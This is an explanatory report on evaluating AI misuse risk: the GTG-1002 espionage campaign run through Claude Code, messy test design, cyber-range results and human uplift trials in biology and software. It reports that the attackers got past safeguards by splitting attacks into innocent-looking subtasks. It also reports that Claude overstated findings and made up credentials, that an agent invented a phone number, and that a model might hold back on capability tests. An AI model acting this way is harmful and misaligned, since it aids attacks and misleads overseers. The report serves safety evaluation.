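In September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation in which an AI had human help, a choice of targets and repeated attempts. Anthropic attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

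Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, built the system that directed the agents, and approved the main escalations, such as moving from surveying a network to breaking in, using stolen passwords, and choosing which data to take. In its shorter account, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one typical sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the AI worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. By those figures, people did only 3 to 5% of the work by time, but they made the decisions that were hardest to undo.

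They also had to check the AI's work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent working alone might have built its next steps on those errors, but a skilled operator would lose only some time to them, since trying a password soon shows whether it works.

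The group's system split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, which helped it get past Claude's safeguards. Splitting the attacks also made the work more like a benchmark, because each agent received a defined job and didn't need to understand the whole operation. A person can therefore make the work less messy for the model by dividing it up, without doing the messy steps themselves. A discount measured on agents that have to organise a project themselves doesn't apply when someone else has organised it for them.

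Outside experts doubted how much the AI had done. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation "a hybrid model" under human direction and found the 90% figure hard to accept. She thought existing scripts and frameworks could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but probably overstated. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing none of the technical traces that would let others identify the attacks, and that Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt". Dan Tentler, founder of a security company, doubted that the attackers could get results from these models that nobody else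 could.

Anthropic was describing its own product and had to correct its claim about the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The 80 to 90% figure is therefore best treated as the company's estimate. But a lower figure wouldn't justify the discount. If people did half the work, then a model with less ability to act alone still contributed to real break-ins, as the argument about human partners predicts. Mitrokotsa's point about existing tools is a better reason for doubt, because it concerns uplift. If the group could have done the same with ordinary scripts, the campaign shows little about what the AI added.

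The results also suggest that a 50% success rate is the wrong standard for this kind of attack. If a handful means about five, the group succeeded against one target in six and still got into the systems of major technology companies and government agencies.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what some attackers can now do but not what a typical attacker achieves.

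### Novices, skilled individuals and well-resourced groups

The same model can have very different effects depending on who uses it. In the table, the three kinds of attacker attempt the five-step pathway with and without a model that succeeds at 77% on each clean step. The attackers' own success rates are invented for illustration.

| Attacker | Own success on a messy step | Own success on a clean step | Finishes alone | Finishes with AI on the clean steps |
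|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20% | 10% | 0.004% | 1.8% |
| Skilled individual | 90% | 30% | 2.2% | 37% |
| Well-resourced group | 95% | 95% | 77% | No gain in success, but faster |

The novice's chance of success grows by the largest factor but remains small. How worrying that is depends on how many novices there are and whether they can retry failed steps. A messy step that novices can't do may protect against them, but neither the model's raw score nor a discounted one shows how much. An evaluator has to observe novices using the model to find out.

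The skilled individual, who is competent in one field but lacks the skills of another, gains the most in percentage points. An example is an experienced laboratory worker who can't program. A discount is most dangerous here, because this person can already do the messy steps that would justify it.

A well-resourced group could hire people for every step, so the AI mainly saves labour. That can still matter a great deal if it lets a team attack 30 networks instead of three. A threshold for such groups should be based on speed and scale, which a success rate on one pathway doesn't measure.

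In computer crime, these attackers are getting harder to tell apart. Anthropic concluded from its analysis of banned accounts that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate AI agents, and no longer in technical skill. Similarly, participants in the hacking contest who had little security knowledge but a lot of experience with AI achieved competitive scores, while those with intermediate security knowledge and little experience with AI solved few puzzles. An evaluator who recruits "novices" should therefore record both their skill with AI and their knowledge of the subject.

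### A test for when a discount is justified

A discount on the AI's score for a whole pathway is justified only if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

| Condition | Question | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous action | Does the threshold concern an AI system that carries out the whole pathway itself? | Score the AI only on the steps that people would need it for |
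| No capable human partner | Are the people who might help unable to do the messy steps or divide up the work? | Use the person's success rate on the steps they would take |
| Costly failure | Does a failed attempt end the project, use up something scarce or go unnoticed? | Calculate the chance over a realistic number of attempts |
| No cleaner pathway | Does every known pathway to this harm include the messy steps? | Assess the cleanest pathway that leads to the same harm |

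Passing the test allows a discount but doesn't set its size, which still has to come from measurements in the same field.

An AI system that tries to survive on its own while evading the police comes closest to meeting the conditions for a discount. Mistakes could expose it, and it has no human partner by default, though an evaluator should consider whether it could pay or deceive people into helping. An espionage campaign like GTG-1002's meets none of the conditions, so evaluators should use the undiscounted score.

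It is harder to decide whether a discount holds when a novice follows an AI's laboratory instructions. The novice may be unable to do the physical steps, and failure may be slow and expensive, but the AI isn't acting autonomously. The relevant measure is how often the novice succeeds with the AI's help, and discounting the AI's score on written questions doesn't provide it. The undiscounted score doesn't either, so relying on it could cause a false alarm. Until someone has measured how often assisted novices succeed, the raw score can justify precautions, but nobody should present it as an estimate of what novices can do.

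For AI research, whether the discount holds depends on how the developer words the threshold. If the threshold refers to AI that does research with almost no human help, the AI can't rely on the company's scientists, and a discount measured on the company's own projects can be reasonable. If it refers to faster progress, as Anthropic's does, the scientists are already doing the messy steps, so a low success rate for agents working alone would be weak evidence of how much faster the whole team is moving.

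## Building messier test suites

Evaluators can build the difficulties of real work into a test instead of discounting the score for leaving them out. This is usually better for misuse thresholds, because nobody has measured how large the discount should be for breaking into a network or doing laboratory work. But a messy test takes longer to build and mark, and a model can fail it for reasons unrelated to the danger.

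### Six ways to make a task messier

The table changes METR's data-conversion task, one step at a time, into the messier job of merging two customer databases. The cost ratings are rough judgements.

| Change to the task | What it reveals | Money | Noise | Comparability between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague instructions: ask only for "one clean customer list" | Whether the model works out, or asks, what a good result is | Low to write, higher to mark | High: people also disagree about what the request means | Weaker: two good answers can look different |
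| Missing context: leave the rules in old emails | Whether the model looks things up before guessing | Moderate: someone has to write a believable archive | Moderate: success may depend on finding one file | Good if every model gets the same archive |
| Limited resources: allow five trial conversions | Whether the model plans its attempts | Low | Low | Good if the limit counts attempts, weaker if it counts dollars |
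| Irreversible actions: a wrong merge overwrites the original | Whether the model checks before it acts | Moderate: people ruin the task too, so timing them takes more attempts | High: one slip decides the run | Good |
| Opponents who react: a fraudster adds false customers and adapts to the checks | Whether the model's plan survives resistance | High with people, low with a script | High with people | Weak unless every model faces the same opponent |
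| Expert review: a database specialist judges the result | Faults that no program checks for | High | Moderate to high: experts disagree | Weaker if the experts change |

Expert review is the easiest of these costs to estimate. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks, the evaluator runs each one six times, and two experts each spend an hour on every result. Reviewing one model would take 240 hours and cost $12,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour for programmers. Experts can also be inconsistent, as the maintainers in METR's code review were, which adds noise to the results.

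Results are harder to compare across models when a test includes an opponent. Human opponents learn from earlier runs, so the tenth model faces a better opponent than the first did. A script stays the same for every model, but later models may learn its patterns. Another AI model can play the opponent cheaply, but the evaluator must keep using the same version for the results to be comparable.

If an evaluator makes all six changes at once and success falls from 77% to 28%, they can't tell which changes mattered. Testing every combination would take 64 versions of each task, but eight are enough for a useful answer: the clean task, one version for each change, and one with all six. Suppose each change alone lowers success from 77% to 70%. If the effects add up on the logistic scale, success on the version with all six should be about 28%. A result of 5% would mean that the difficulties make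 each other worse, as when an opponent exploits an irreversible mistake. In that case, a discount that adds a separate penalty for each messiness factor would be too small.

### Fair and unfair vagueness

Some test builders oppose adding vagueness. Drawing on Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks for AI agents, Bercovich (2026) argues in *Good Benchmarks* that a task should leave nothing to guesswork. Task writers often start with a task that models can do and delete words from the instructions until the models fail. The task then looks hard, but the models may only be missing one fact. Bercovich would also reject any task that needs subjective marking, such as making a game more fun.

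That standard would rule out much of what a messy suite is meant to test, since working out what somebody wants is part of most jobs. But the complaint is right about facts that nobody could find out. Evaluators could reasonably include a task if a competent person, given the same files and the same chance to ask questions, could work out what it requires. For example, they can fairly leave the sales department's definition of a customer out of the instructions if it is in an old email, but not if it exists only in the task author's head, because then both people and models can only guess.

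Bercovich describes several checks for unfair tasks that also work for messy tasks. One is to put the disputed information back into the instructions. If success jumps from rare to nearly certain, the task was testing whether the model knew that one piece of information. In a messy suite, this result needs a further look, because if the model could have found the information by searching, its failure to search is a real weakness.

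Another check is to tell the agent which method to use. If it still fails, the marking program may accept only the solution that the task's author wrote. Evaluators should also read failed runs in small batches. When several runs reach the same wrong answer, or fail at a point that the author didn't expect to be hard, the fault may be in the task. For example, an agent might fail a payments task because it put a dollar sign in a field where the program required a plain number.

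People need to do these checks. An AI reviewer on Terminal Bench, for example, objected to a task because one of its tests assumed that a person was less than three metres tall. Some of the best tasks took an author and a reviewer well over 40 hours of combined work. At that rate, a suite of 20 tasks would take more than 800 hours to prepare.

The effort is most worthwhile when a developer would use weaker safeguards if the model failed the test. A model that could do the dangerous work may fail an unfair task, and a developer who trusts the result will miss the danger. With a clean test, the usual worry is that a model will pass even though it can't do the real work.

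### METR's longer tasks and judgment tasks

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues made the test suite longer and more open-ended. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher had doubted that this could be done in time, warning that colleagues might struggle to create new software tasks that could measure agents' true horizons.

Newsroom America reported that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a program can check. But longer tasks make the results depend more on time ratings that few people have tested. Even before the update, METR estimated that capping every task's rating at eight hours would lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. A suite with month-long tasks relies even more on estimates, because timing people on them is expensive.

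The judgment tasks are not tied to time. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the evaluation-design task, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is lower than METR's standard for designs it would use. The safest reading is that the designs improved a good deal in a year but were still not useful.

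A verdict such as "borderline above the bar" has no unit, so an evaluator can't divide it by three or use it to tell whether useful designs are three months or three years away. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to check.

The models' weak judgment is a serious obstacle if a threshold requires an AI system to run a research programme alone, but it matters less for a threshold like Anthropic's, which concerns the speed of research. METR tested public models, and a developer may be using stronger ones internally.

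### Tests that become training material

Tasks that can be marked automatically are convenient for testing, but also for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Kapoor and colleagues write that a task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. They add that Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a training platform. Keeping the test tasks secret helps only partly, because the training tasks may closely resemble them.

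This creates a problem for anyone who builds messy tasks with automatic marking. If an evaluator hides the conversion rules in an email archive, developers may train their models on thousands of invented archives, and the models will learn to search the archive first. That is a real improvement if it carries over to asking a colleague or inspecting an unfamiliar network, but if it works only on invented archives, the test no longer measures what it was meant to.

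To check whether improvement on automatically marked tasks transfers, an evaluator can keep a second group of differently designed tasks that experts mark. If a new model gains 20 points on the automatically marked tasks but only five on the second group, much of the improvement probably hasn't transferred.

Keeping test tasks secret also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and when it tests open models on them, it uses only computing providers that retain no data. Kapoor and colleagues publish the full logs of their test so that others can check their conclusions, and they accept that future agents may come across descriptions of it. Publishing does little harm if evaluators will run the test only once. A regulator who wants to reuse a test on successive models should keep the tasks private and let a few independent reviewers read the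 logs.

### Open-world evaluations and the app-publishing test

Kapoor and colleagues propose going further and giving up large, automatically marked suites for part of the work. An open-world evaluation is a test on one or a few long, messy tasks in a realistic setting, which evaluators judge by reading closely what the agent did. They describe such tests along five dimensions:

- **Openness:** the agent deals with live services or real users, not a closed test environment.
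- **Complexity and duration:** the task would take a person days or weeks, in many connected steps.
- **Number of tasks:** there are few enough for evaluators to examine each one closely.
- **Human intervention:** people may remove obstacles unrelated to the ability under test.
- **Method of evaluation:** evaluators rely mainly on the agent's logs, not on a single score.

A test doesn't need all five features to qualify. Kapoor and colleagues include Anthropic's C compiler project, even though its agents wrote the large program inside a closed environment, because it was a single long task with human help and close reading of the results.

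They argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do. Scores can be too high because benchmarks leave out the messiness of real work and developers can train towards them. They can be too low because an agent fails on something incidental, such as a website's rate limit, or because nobody will pay for hundreds of expensive attempts. The compiler project cost about $20,000, so running 20 tasks of that size six times each would cost about $2.4 million. A developer worried about a determined attacker needs to know what the model can do at its best, but a large suite measures average performance on a modest budget.

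In their first test, an agent had to publish an app in Apple's App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in agent software called OpenClaw. The app, for breathing exercises, was deliberately simple. The difficulty was in Apple's process, which involved certificates, compliance questionnaires, a privacy policy and a review that the evaluators didn't control.

The agent took about 45 minutes to build the app, put a privacy policy online, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because of the mislaid login details.

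| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the accounts, computer and logging | $50 and about eight hours of a person's time |
| Building and submitting the app | $25 |
| Checking for Apple's decision over ten days | About $975 |

Waiting for feedback accounted for nearly all the cost. Partway through, without being prompted, the agent handed the checks to subagents and kept shorter notes, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A test that ended when the app was ready would have missed both the expense of slow feedback and the agent's response to it.

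The logs also recorded the agent making up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, which the outcome didn't reveal. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its store screenshot had formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so even a real organisation's acceptance is a coarse measure of quality.

The test was less messy than its setting suggested, because Apple's reviewers raised no substantial objections and the agent never had to answer criticism or revise its work for someone else. The result is good evidence that an agent can get through a long bureaucratic procedure when nothing goes wrong on the reviewers' side.

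It is also a single success, and an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time will sometimes succeed on its first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate over many attempts, or for a given budget, where evaluators can afford it. At $1,000 a run, 20 runs would cost $20,000, though they think changes to the agent software could cut that tenfold. For some misuse thresholds, one success may be enough, because an attacker who loses little by failing needs only a low success rate.

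### A 32-step network attack without defenders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a test that falls between a benchmark and an open-world evaluation. An agent has to carry out a 32-step attack from start to finish on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. In AISI's published results, a model first completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later result was 6 of 10.

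Testing the whole chain avoids the problems of multiplying separate scores. If an agent succeeded on each step 90% of the time and every failure were final, it would complete all 32 steps about 3% of the time. Under the same assumption, finishing six times in ten would require a 98.4% success rate on every step. An agent that finishes that often is more likely recovering from failed steps, which multiplication leaves out.

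Ten attempts each are too few to rank two models. If the models were equally capable, six or more of the nine successes in the 20 attempts would still come from the later model about 18% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each model. But the first three successes were enough for a regulator who only needs to know whether a model can complete the attack at all.

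The more important limit is that the network has no active defenders. To see how much that could matter, suppose that each step carries a fixed chance of detection and that detection ends the attack:

| Chance of detection at each step | Completion rate, starting from 3 in 10 | Completion rate, starting from 6 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% |
| 1% | 22% | 43% |
| 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 5% | 6% | 12% |
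| 10% | 1% | 2% |

Small differences in the defence have a large effect over 32 steps. A 5% chance of being stopped at each step cuts the completion rate by a factor of five. Real defenders are less predictable than this. They may notice an intruder but take a day to respond, by which time a fast agent has finished. Agents that know someone is watching may also move more quietly than they do on a range with no defenders.

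AISI's result is therefore a better guide to unmonitored networks than to those with a security team. It is still useful because some attackers, like the one Amazon tracked, look for weak protection. A threshold for attacks on a well-defended power grid needs a different test.

Evaluators could add defenders in two stages. First, they would install ordinary monitoring and record every alarm without acting on it. Agents would face the same network as before, so their scores would stay comparable with earlier ones, and the recordings would show how far each attack got before the first alarm. In the second stage, people or software would respond to alarms by closing accounts and disconnecting machines. That costs more and makes runs harder to compare, so evaluators could save it for models that often finish before setting off an alarm. Both stages need strict isolation, because agents broke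 into real systems during tests in 2026.

### When people may help during a test

Kapoor and colleagues ask evaluators to record when, why and how people helped. The threshold determines which obstacles count as unrelated to the ability being tested. Kapoor and colleagues treat the misplaced login details as a memory problem rather than a gap in capability, because the agent recovered once someone prompted it. That is reasonable for a misuse threshold, since an attacker could give the same reminder in seconds. For an AI system acting alone, keeping track of its own login details over ten days is part of the ability being tested, so losing them should count as a failure.

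| Kind of help | Threshold for an AI acting alone | Threshold for misuse by people |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the test's own software after a crash | Allow | Allow |
| Doing a step that only a person can do, such as an identity check | Allow only if the AI could plausibly get someone to do it | Allow |
| Reminding the agent of information it already has | Count as a failure | Allow |
| Correcting a mistaken plan | Count as a failure | Allow if the expected attacker has the skill to notice the mistake |

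Evaluators can serve both kinds of threshold with one set of runs by reporting two results. In the first, a run counts as failed as soon as the agent needs help with the task. In the second, the run continues, and evaluators report how many minutes people spent on it. A model that needs two hours of expert correction to finish is less worrying in novices' hands than one that needs a single reminder.

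The rules about asking for help can also change what the agent does. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was being evaluated, that they would count avoidable requests for help, and that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. They suspect that these instructions may have encouraged it to invent the phone number instead of asking for it.

They also argue that telling the agent about the test does little harm to a capability evaluation, because an agent that completes a task has shown that it can. This reasoning applies only when the agent succeeds. An agent that recognised a test of dangerous abilities might hold back, and its low score would then be weak evidence of what it could do. A developer who wants to treat a failure as evidence of inability should check the logs for signs that the agent gave up early or avoided an obvious step.

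### Using clean tests to predict messy results

Few developers will run a full messy suite on every new model. They can run it on some models, learn how messy scores relate to clean ones, and use the clean suite in between. One way to put both kinds of task on the same scale comes from *BRIDGE* (2026), which applies a method from educational testing:

success probability = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply success on the task changes with ability. The method estimates all three from many models' results on several benchmarks. On the tasks studied, difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete them, so each level of difficulty corresponds to a task length.

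An evaluator can measure a task's messiness by finding how long a clean task must be to be equally hard for models. Suppose a messy task takes people four hours but is as hard for models as a clean 12-hour task. Its messiness then has the same effect as tripling its length. If the factor is close to three for most messy tasks, dividing a model's horizon by three is a fair approximation. If it ranges from one to 20, no single discount will work, and the evaluator should find out which difficulties produce the high values.

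Evaluators still have to measure how long the messy tasks take people. *BRIDGE* is mainly meant to infer those times for a new benchmark from models' results alone. On a messy benchmark, this method would count the difficulty added by messiness as extra length and label the four-hour task as 12 hours. Evaluators also can't assume that changes that make a task harder for people make it harder for models. When METR hid the names in its document-search task, people slowed down and o1 did better.

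The simplest calibration compares clean and messy versions of the same tasks, but it may need many pairs. Suppose success falls by 21 points on average, from 77% to 56%, and the size of the fall varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points. With ten pairs, the 95% interval is about 25 points either way, so the evaluator can't rule out that messiness made no difference. With forty pairs, it narrows to about 11 points either way. If each messy version takes 40 hours to write and review, forty pairs take 1,600 hours.

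Once the pairs exist, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Run several generations of models on both suites.
2. Leave out the newest model, fit the relationship between clean and messy scores on the others, and predict the newest model's messy score.
3. If the prediction is accurate, test later models on the clean suite and on a small sample of messy tasks.
4. Run the full messy suite again if the sample disagrees with the prediction, if developers change how they train models, or if a model gets close to the threshold.

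The second step matters most, because the evaluator will apply the relationship to models newer than any in the data. At $1,000 a run, going from 40 messy tasks with six runs each to eight tasks with three runs each would cut the cost per model from $240,000 to $24,000. Running the clean suite also takes time. METR's evaluations involve about 1,000 runs and usually take at least one to two weeks, partly because people check runs in which the model may have cheated.

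Evaluators can check a messy suite against records of real work. For example, OpenAI's agents were far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code for serving models. If agents tested on a messy suite for AI research were instead better at writing serving code, the suite would probably contain the wrong difficulties.

Changing either test suite breaks the relationship between the two. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, models' time horizons shifted, mostly because of the changed tasks and random noise, and only slightly because of new software for running the tests. Evaluators should therefore run a few older models on both the old and new suites before comparing new scores with old ones.

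The substitution also fails once a model passes almost every clean task. Models with horizons of 20 and 200 hours then get nearly the same clean score, though one may be much better at messy work. A developer who wants to argue that messiness keeps such a model below a threshold has to run the messy tests.

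## Running field trials

Even a messy test measures only the AI's performance. Whether novices could follow its instructions in a laboratory also depends on their manual skill, their patience and whether they notice wrong answers, so researchers running a field trial need to watch novices try the work with and without the AI.

### Designing a trial

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of this kind or were running one. The trials they discussed had from fewer than 20 to almost 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Their experience suggests what a designer has to settle and how each choice can go wrong:

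| Choice | What to settle | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Who stands in for the attacker | Students or paid professionals have different motives and skills |
| Comparison group | What people use instead of the AI | People without the AI use it secretly, or get tips from those who have it |
| Stand-in task | Which harmless work needs the same skills | The trial covers one pathway and readers assume it covers them all |
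| Outcome | What counts as success, and who judges it | Hardly anyone finishes, so the groups look alike |
| Sample size | How small a difference the trial must detect | The trial misses an effect that matters |
| Decision rule | What each possible result will lead to | The developer picks an interpretation after seeing the data |

The choice of comparison group can affect the measured uplift as much as the AI does. Suppose 6% of novices finish a task with ordinary internet search, and each new model raises the completion rate by a third. A developer who compares each model only with the last one will find a modest uplift of 1.3 times in each of five trials, while the completion rate rises from 6% to 25%. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. A threshold therefore needs a fixed reference point, such as internet search without AI.

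The AI also has to stay the same during the trial. Another interviewee saw a model begin to refuse more requests after an update, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. If some participants had used the model before the update and others after it, the trial would have mixed two treatments. Developers can prevent this by giving researchers a frozen copy of the model.

The developer sets the decision rule before the trial, starting with the smallest effect that would justify safeguards, such as a doubling of the share of novices who finish. The trial will produce a range of plausible effects. If the whole range is below a doubling, the developer may relax the safeguards for that model. If the whole range is above a doubling, the safeguards stay. The rule should also keep them in place if the range includes a doubling, because the trial hasn't settled whether the effect is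 large enough to justify them.

### The wet-lab trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience of laboratory biology. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer.

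All participants first had four hours of training in how to use AI models. The researchers then randomly gave 77 of them the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block some requests. Participants came to the laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone and could retry a task as often as they liked.

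The five tasks together imitated the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use, and the inventory included materials they didn't need. The researchers used harmless materials and left the tasks unconnected so that finishing all five would not produce anything dangerous. They blocked AI tools on the internet group's computers. Two coordinators collected and shuffled the samples so the people judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

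The main outcome, which the researchers registered before the trial began, was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks.

| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Both groups did far worse than anyone had expected, and the AI group finished slightly less often. Results on individual tasks looked better for the AI group. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

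That last count is weaker evidence than it sounds. The same people appear in every step, and someone who starts well is more likely to reach all the later ones, so the 21 results are not independent. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence using a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

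The same statistical model directly estimates that AI makes completing the core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. It gives a 78% probability that the AI helped at all. It would be a mistake to cube 1.4 instead and conclude that AI makes completing the core tasks 2.7 times as likely.

### The smallest effect the trial could have detected

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. With 76 or 77 people in each group and the one-sided exact test that Hong and colleagues used, the trial had 80% power only if the AI more than tripled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 22%. Five people in the internet group finished, so at least 13 in the AI group had to finish for the result to be significant.

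The paper's own calculation is somewhat more favourable but leads to the same conclusion. It gives the trial 36% power if the AI doubled the odds of completion, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial would therefore have missed an effect of that size almost two times in three. Power rises to 73% if the AI tripled the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

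The researchers had planned for 90% power, and on their assumptions 75 people per group were enough. The plan failed because so few people finished. When an outcome is rare, a trial needs many more participants to detect the same proportional change, as the table shows for the same test at 80% power:

| Completion without AI | Completion with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 22% | 75 |
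| 6.6% | 13.2% | 280 |
| 6.6% | 9.2% | 1,370 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,020 |

The third row is for a 1.4-fold effect, the size the researchers' combined analysis suggests. Each participant had up to 156 hours of laboratory time, so a trial large enough to confirm that effect would take more than 400,000 hours.

A trial can need fewer participants if it measures how far each one gets through the steps, rather than only whether they have finished after eight weeks. Measuring progress separates someone who nearly finished from someone who never started. But a developer would have to decide before the trial how much progress is dangerous, and extra progress may matter little if the last step is the one that stops people.

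### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no danger"

The trial's 95% range for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's completion rate. If the internet group's rate is 6.6%, the AI group's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 17%. The data are therefore compatible with the AI lowering novices' chances of completion and with it more than doubling them.

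Under the decision rule above, with the limit set at a doubling as the smallest effect that matters, this trial is inconclusive and the safeguards stay. If the developer had set the limit at a tripling, the whole range would fall below it and the developer would clear the models on the same data. A developer who chose the limit after seeing the results could justify either decision.

A trial needs more people to show that an effect is small than to show that it is large. If 6.6% of novices finished with or without the AI, a trial would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate.

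The result is still evidence against the fear that mid-2025 models could turn an ordinary undergraduate into a competent virologist in two months. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI got about three times as many answers right on written and computer-based biology tasks, while the best estimate of the benefit here is a factor of 1.4. The people, tasks and models differed, so dividing one number by the other doesn't show how much to discount biology test results, but the comparison suggests that much of the benefit seen on those tasks disappears in the lab.

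The trial also didn't require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps, all of which would make a real project harder. But participants couldn't study at home, ask an expert or work as a team, as a real group could.

### Anthropic's trials on written plans

In a cheaper design, people write a plan and experts grade it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes one such trial by Anthropic in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of its comparison of seven AI developers. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps. The comparison lists no such trial for the other six developers.

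Grading on a scale helps a small trial, because every participant contributes a score even if nobody writes a workable plan. But with ten people in each group, the trial has 80% power only for differences of a little over one standard deviation, which means the average person with AI would have to beat roughly 87% of those without it. A trial this small can detect a very large effect, but finding no significant difference wouldn't rule out a moderate one.

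Written plans can also make an AI look more useful than it would be in practice. Language models are good at producing complete, well-organised documents, and a grader with a list of steps rewards these qualities. Nobody carries out the plan during grading, so an instruction that is subtly wrong or takes practice to follow causes no failure. In the wet-lab trial, the AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was about as likely to request the correct ones. A plan written at that stage would have looked more advanced without being more accurate. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows physical technique better than text does.

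The error can also go the other way. Someone at the bench can describe a failure to the AI and get help, while someone writing a plan never learns that the plan failed. Anthropic's trial also covered acquisition, which the wet-lab trial left out. The two kinds of trial are therefore best treated as evidence about different steps of a pathway. A large uplift in planning justifies concern about the planning steps, but the physical steps need to be measured separately.

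### METR's developer trial and why it became hard to repeat

A trial can use far fewer participants when each person can do the work many times. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited only 16 software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI. Each developer worked both with and without AI. This design wouldn't suit the wet-lab trial, because someone who has learned a technique with the AI's help can't unlearn it.

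The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% range of 2% to 39% longer. They spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

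That slowdown result is now out of date. It came from early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. The finding about self-reports has held up better. Tasks took about one and a half times as long as they would have if the developers' estimates of the time saved had been right, so a company shouldn't decide whether AI has sped up its research by asking its staff.

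METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now appeared to cut working time by 18% (with a range from 38% less to 9% more) for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% (15% less to 9% more) for the 47 new recruits. METR (2026) called the results an unreliable signal because people increasingly refused to work without AI.

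Some developers wouldn't join METR's study because it took AI away for half their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some participants started an AI agent and worked on something else while it ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

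A trial underestimates the time AI saves if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them but doesn't affect the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the trial measures only 17%. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason.

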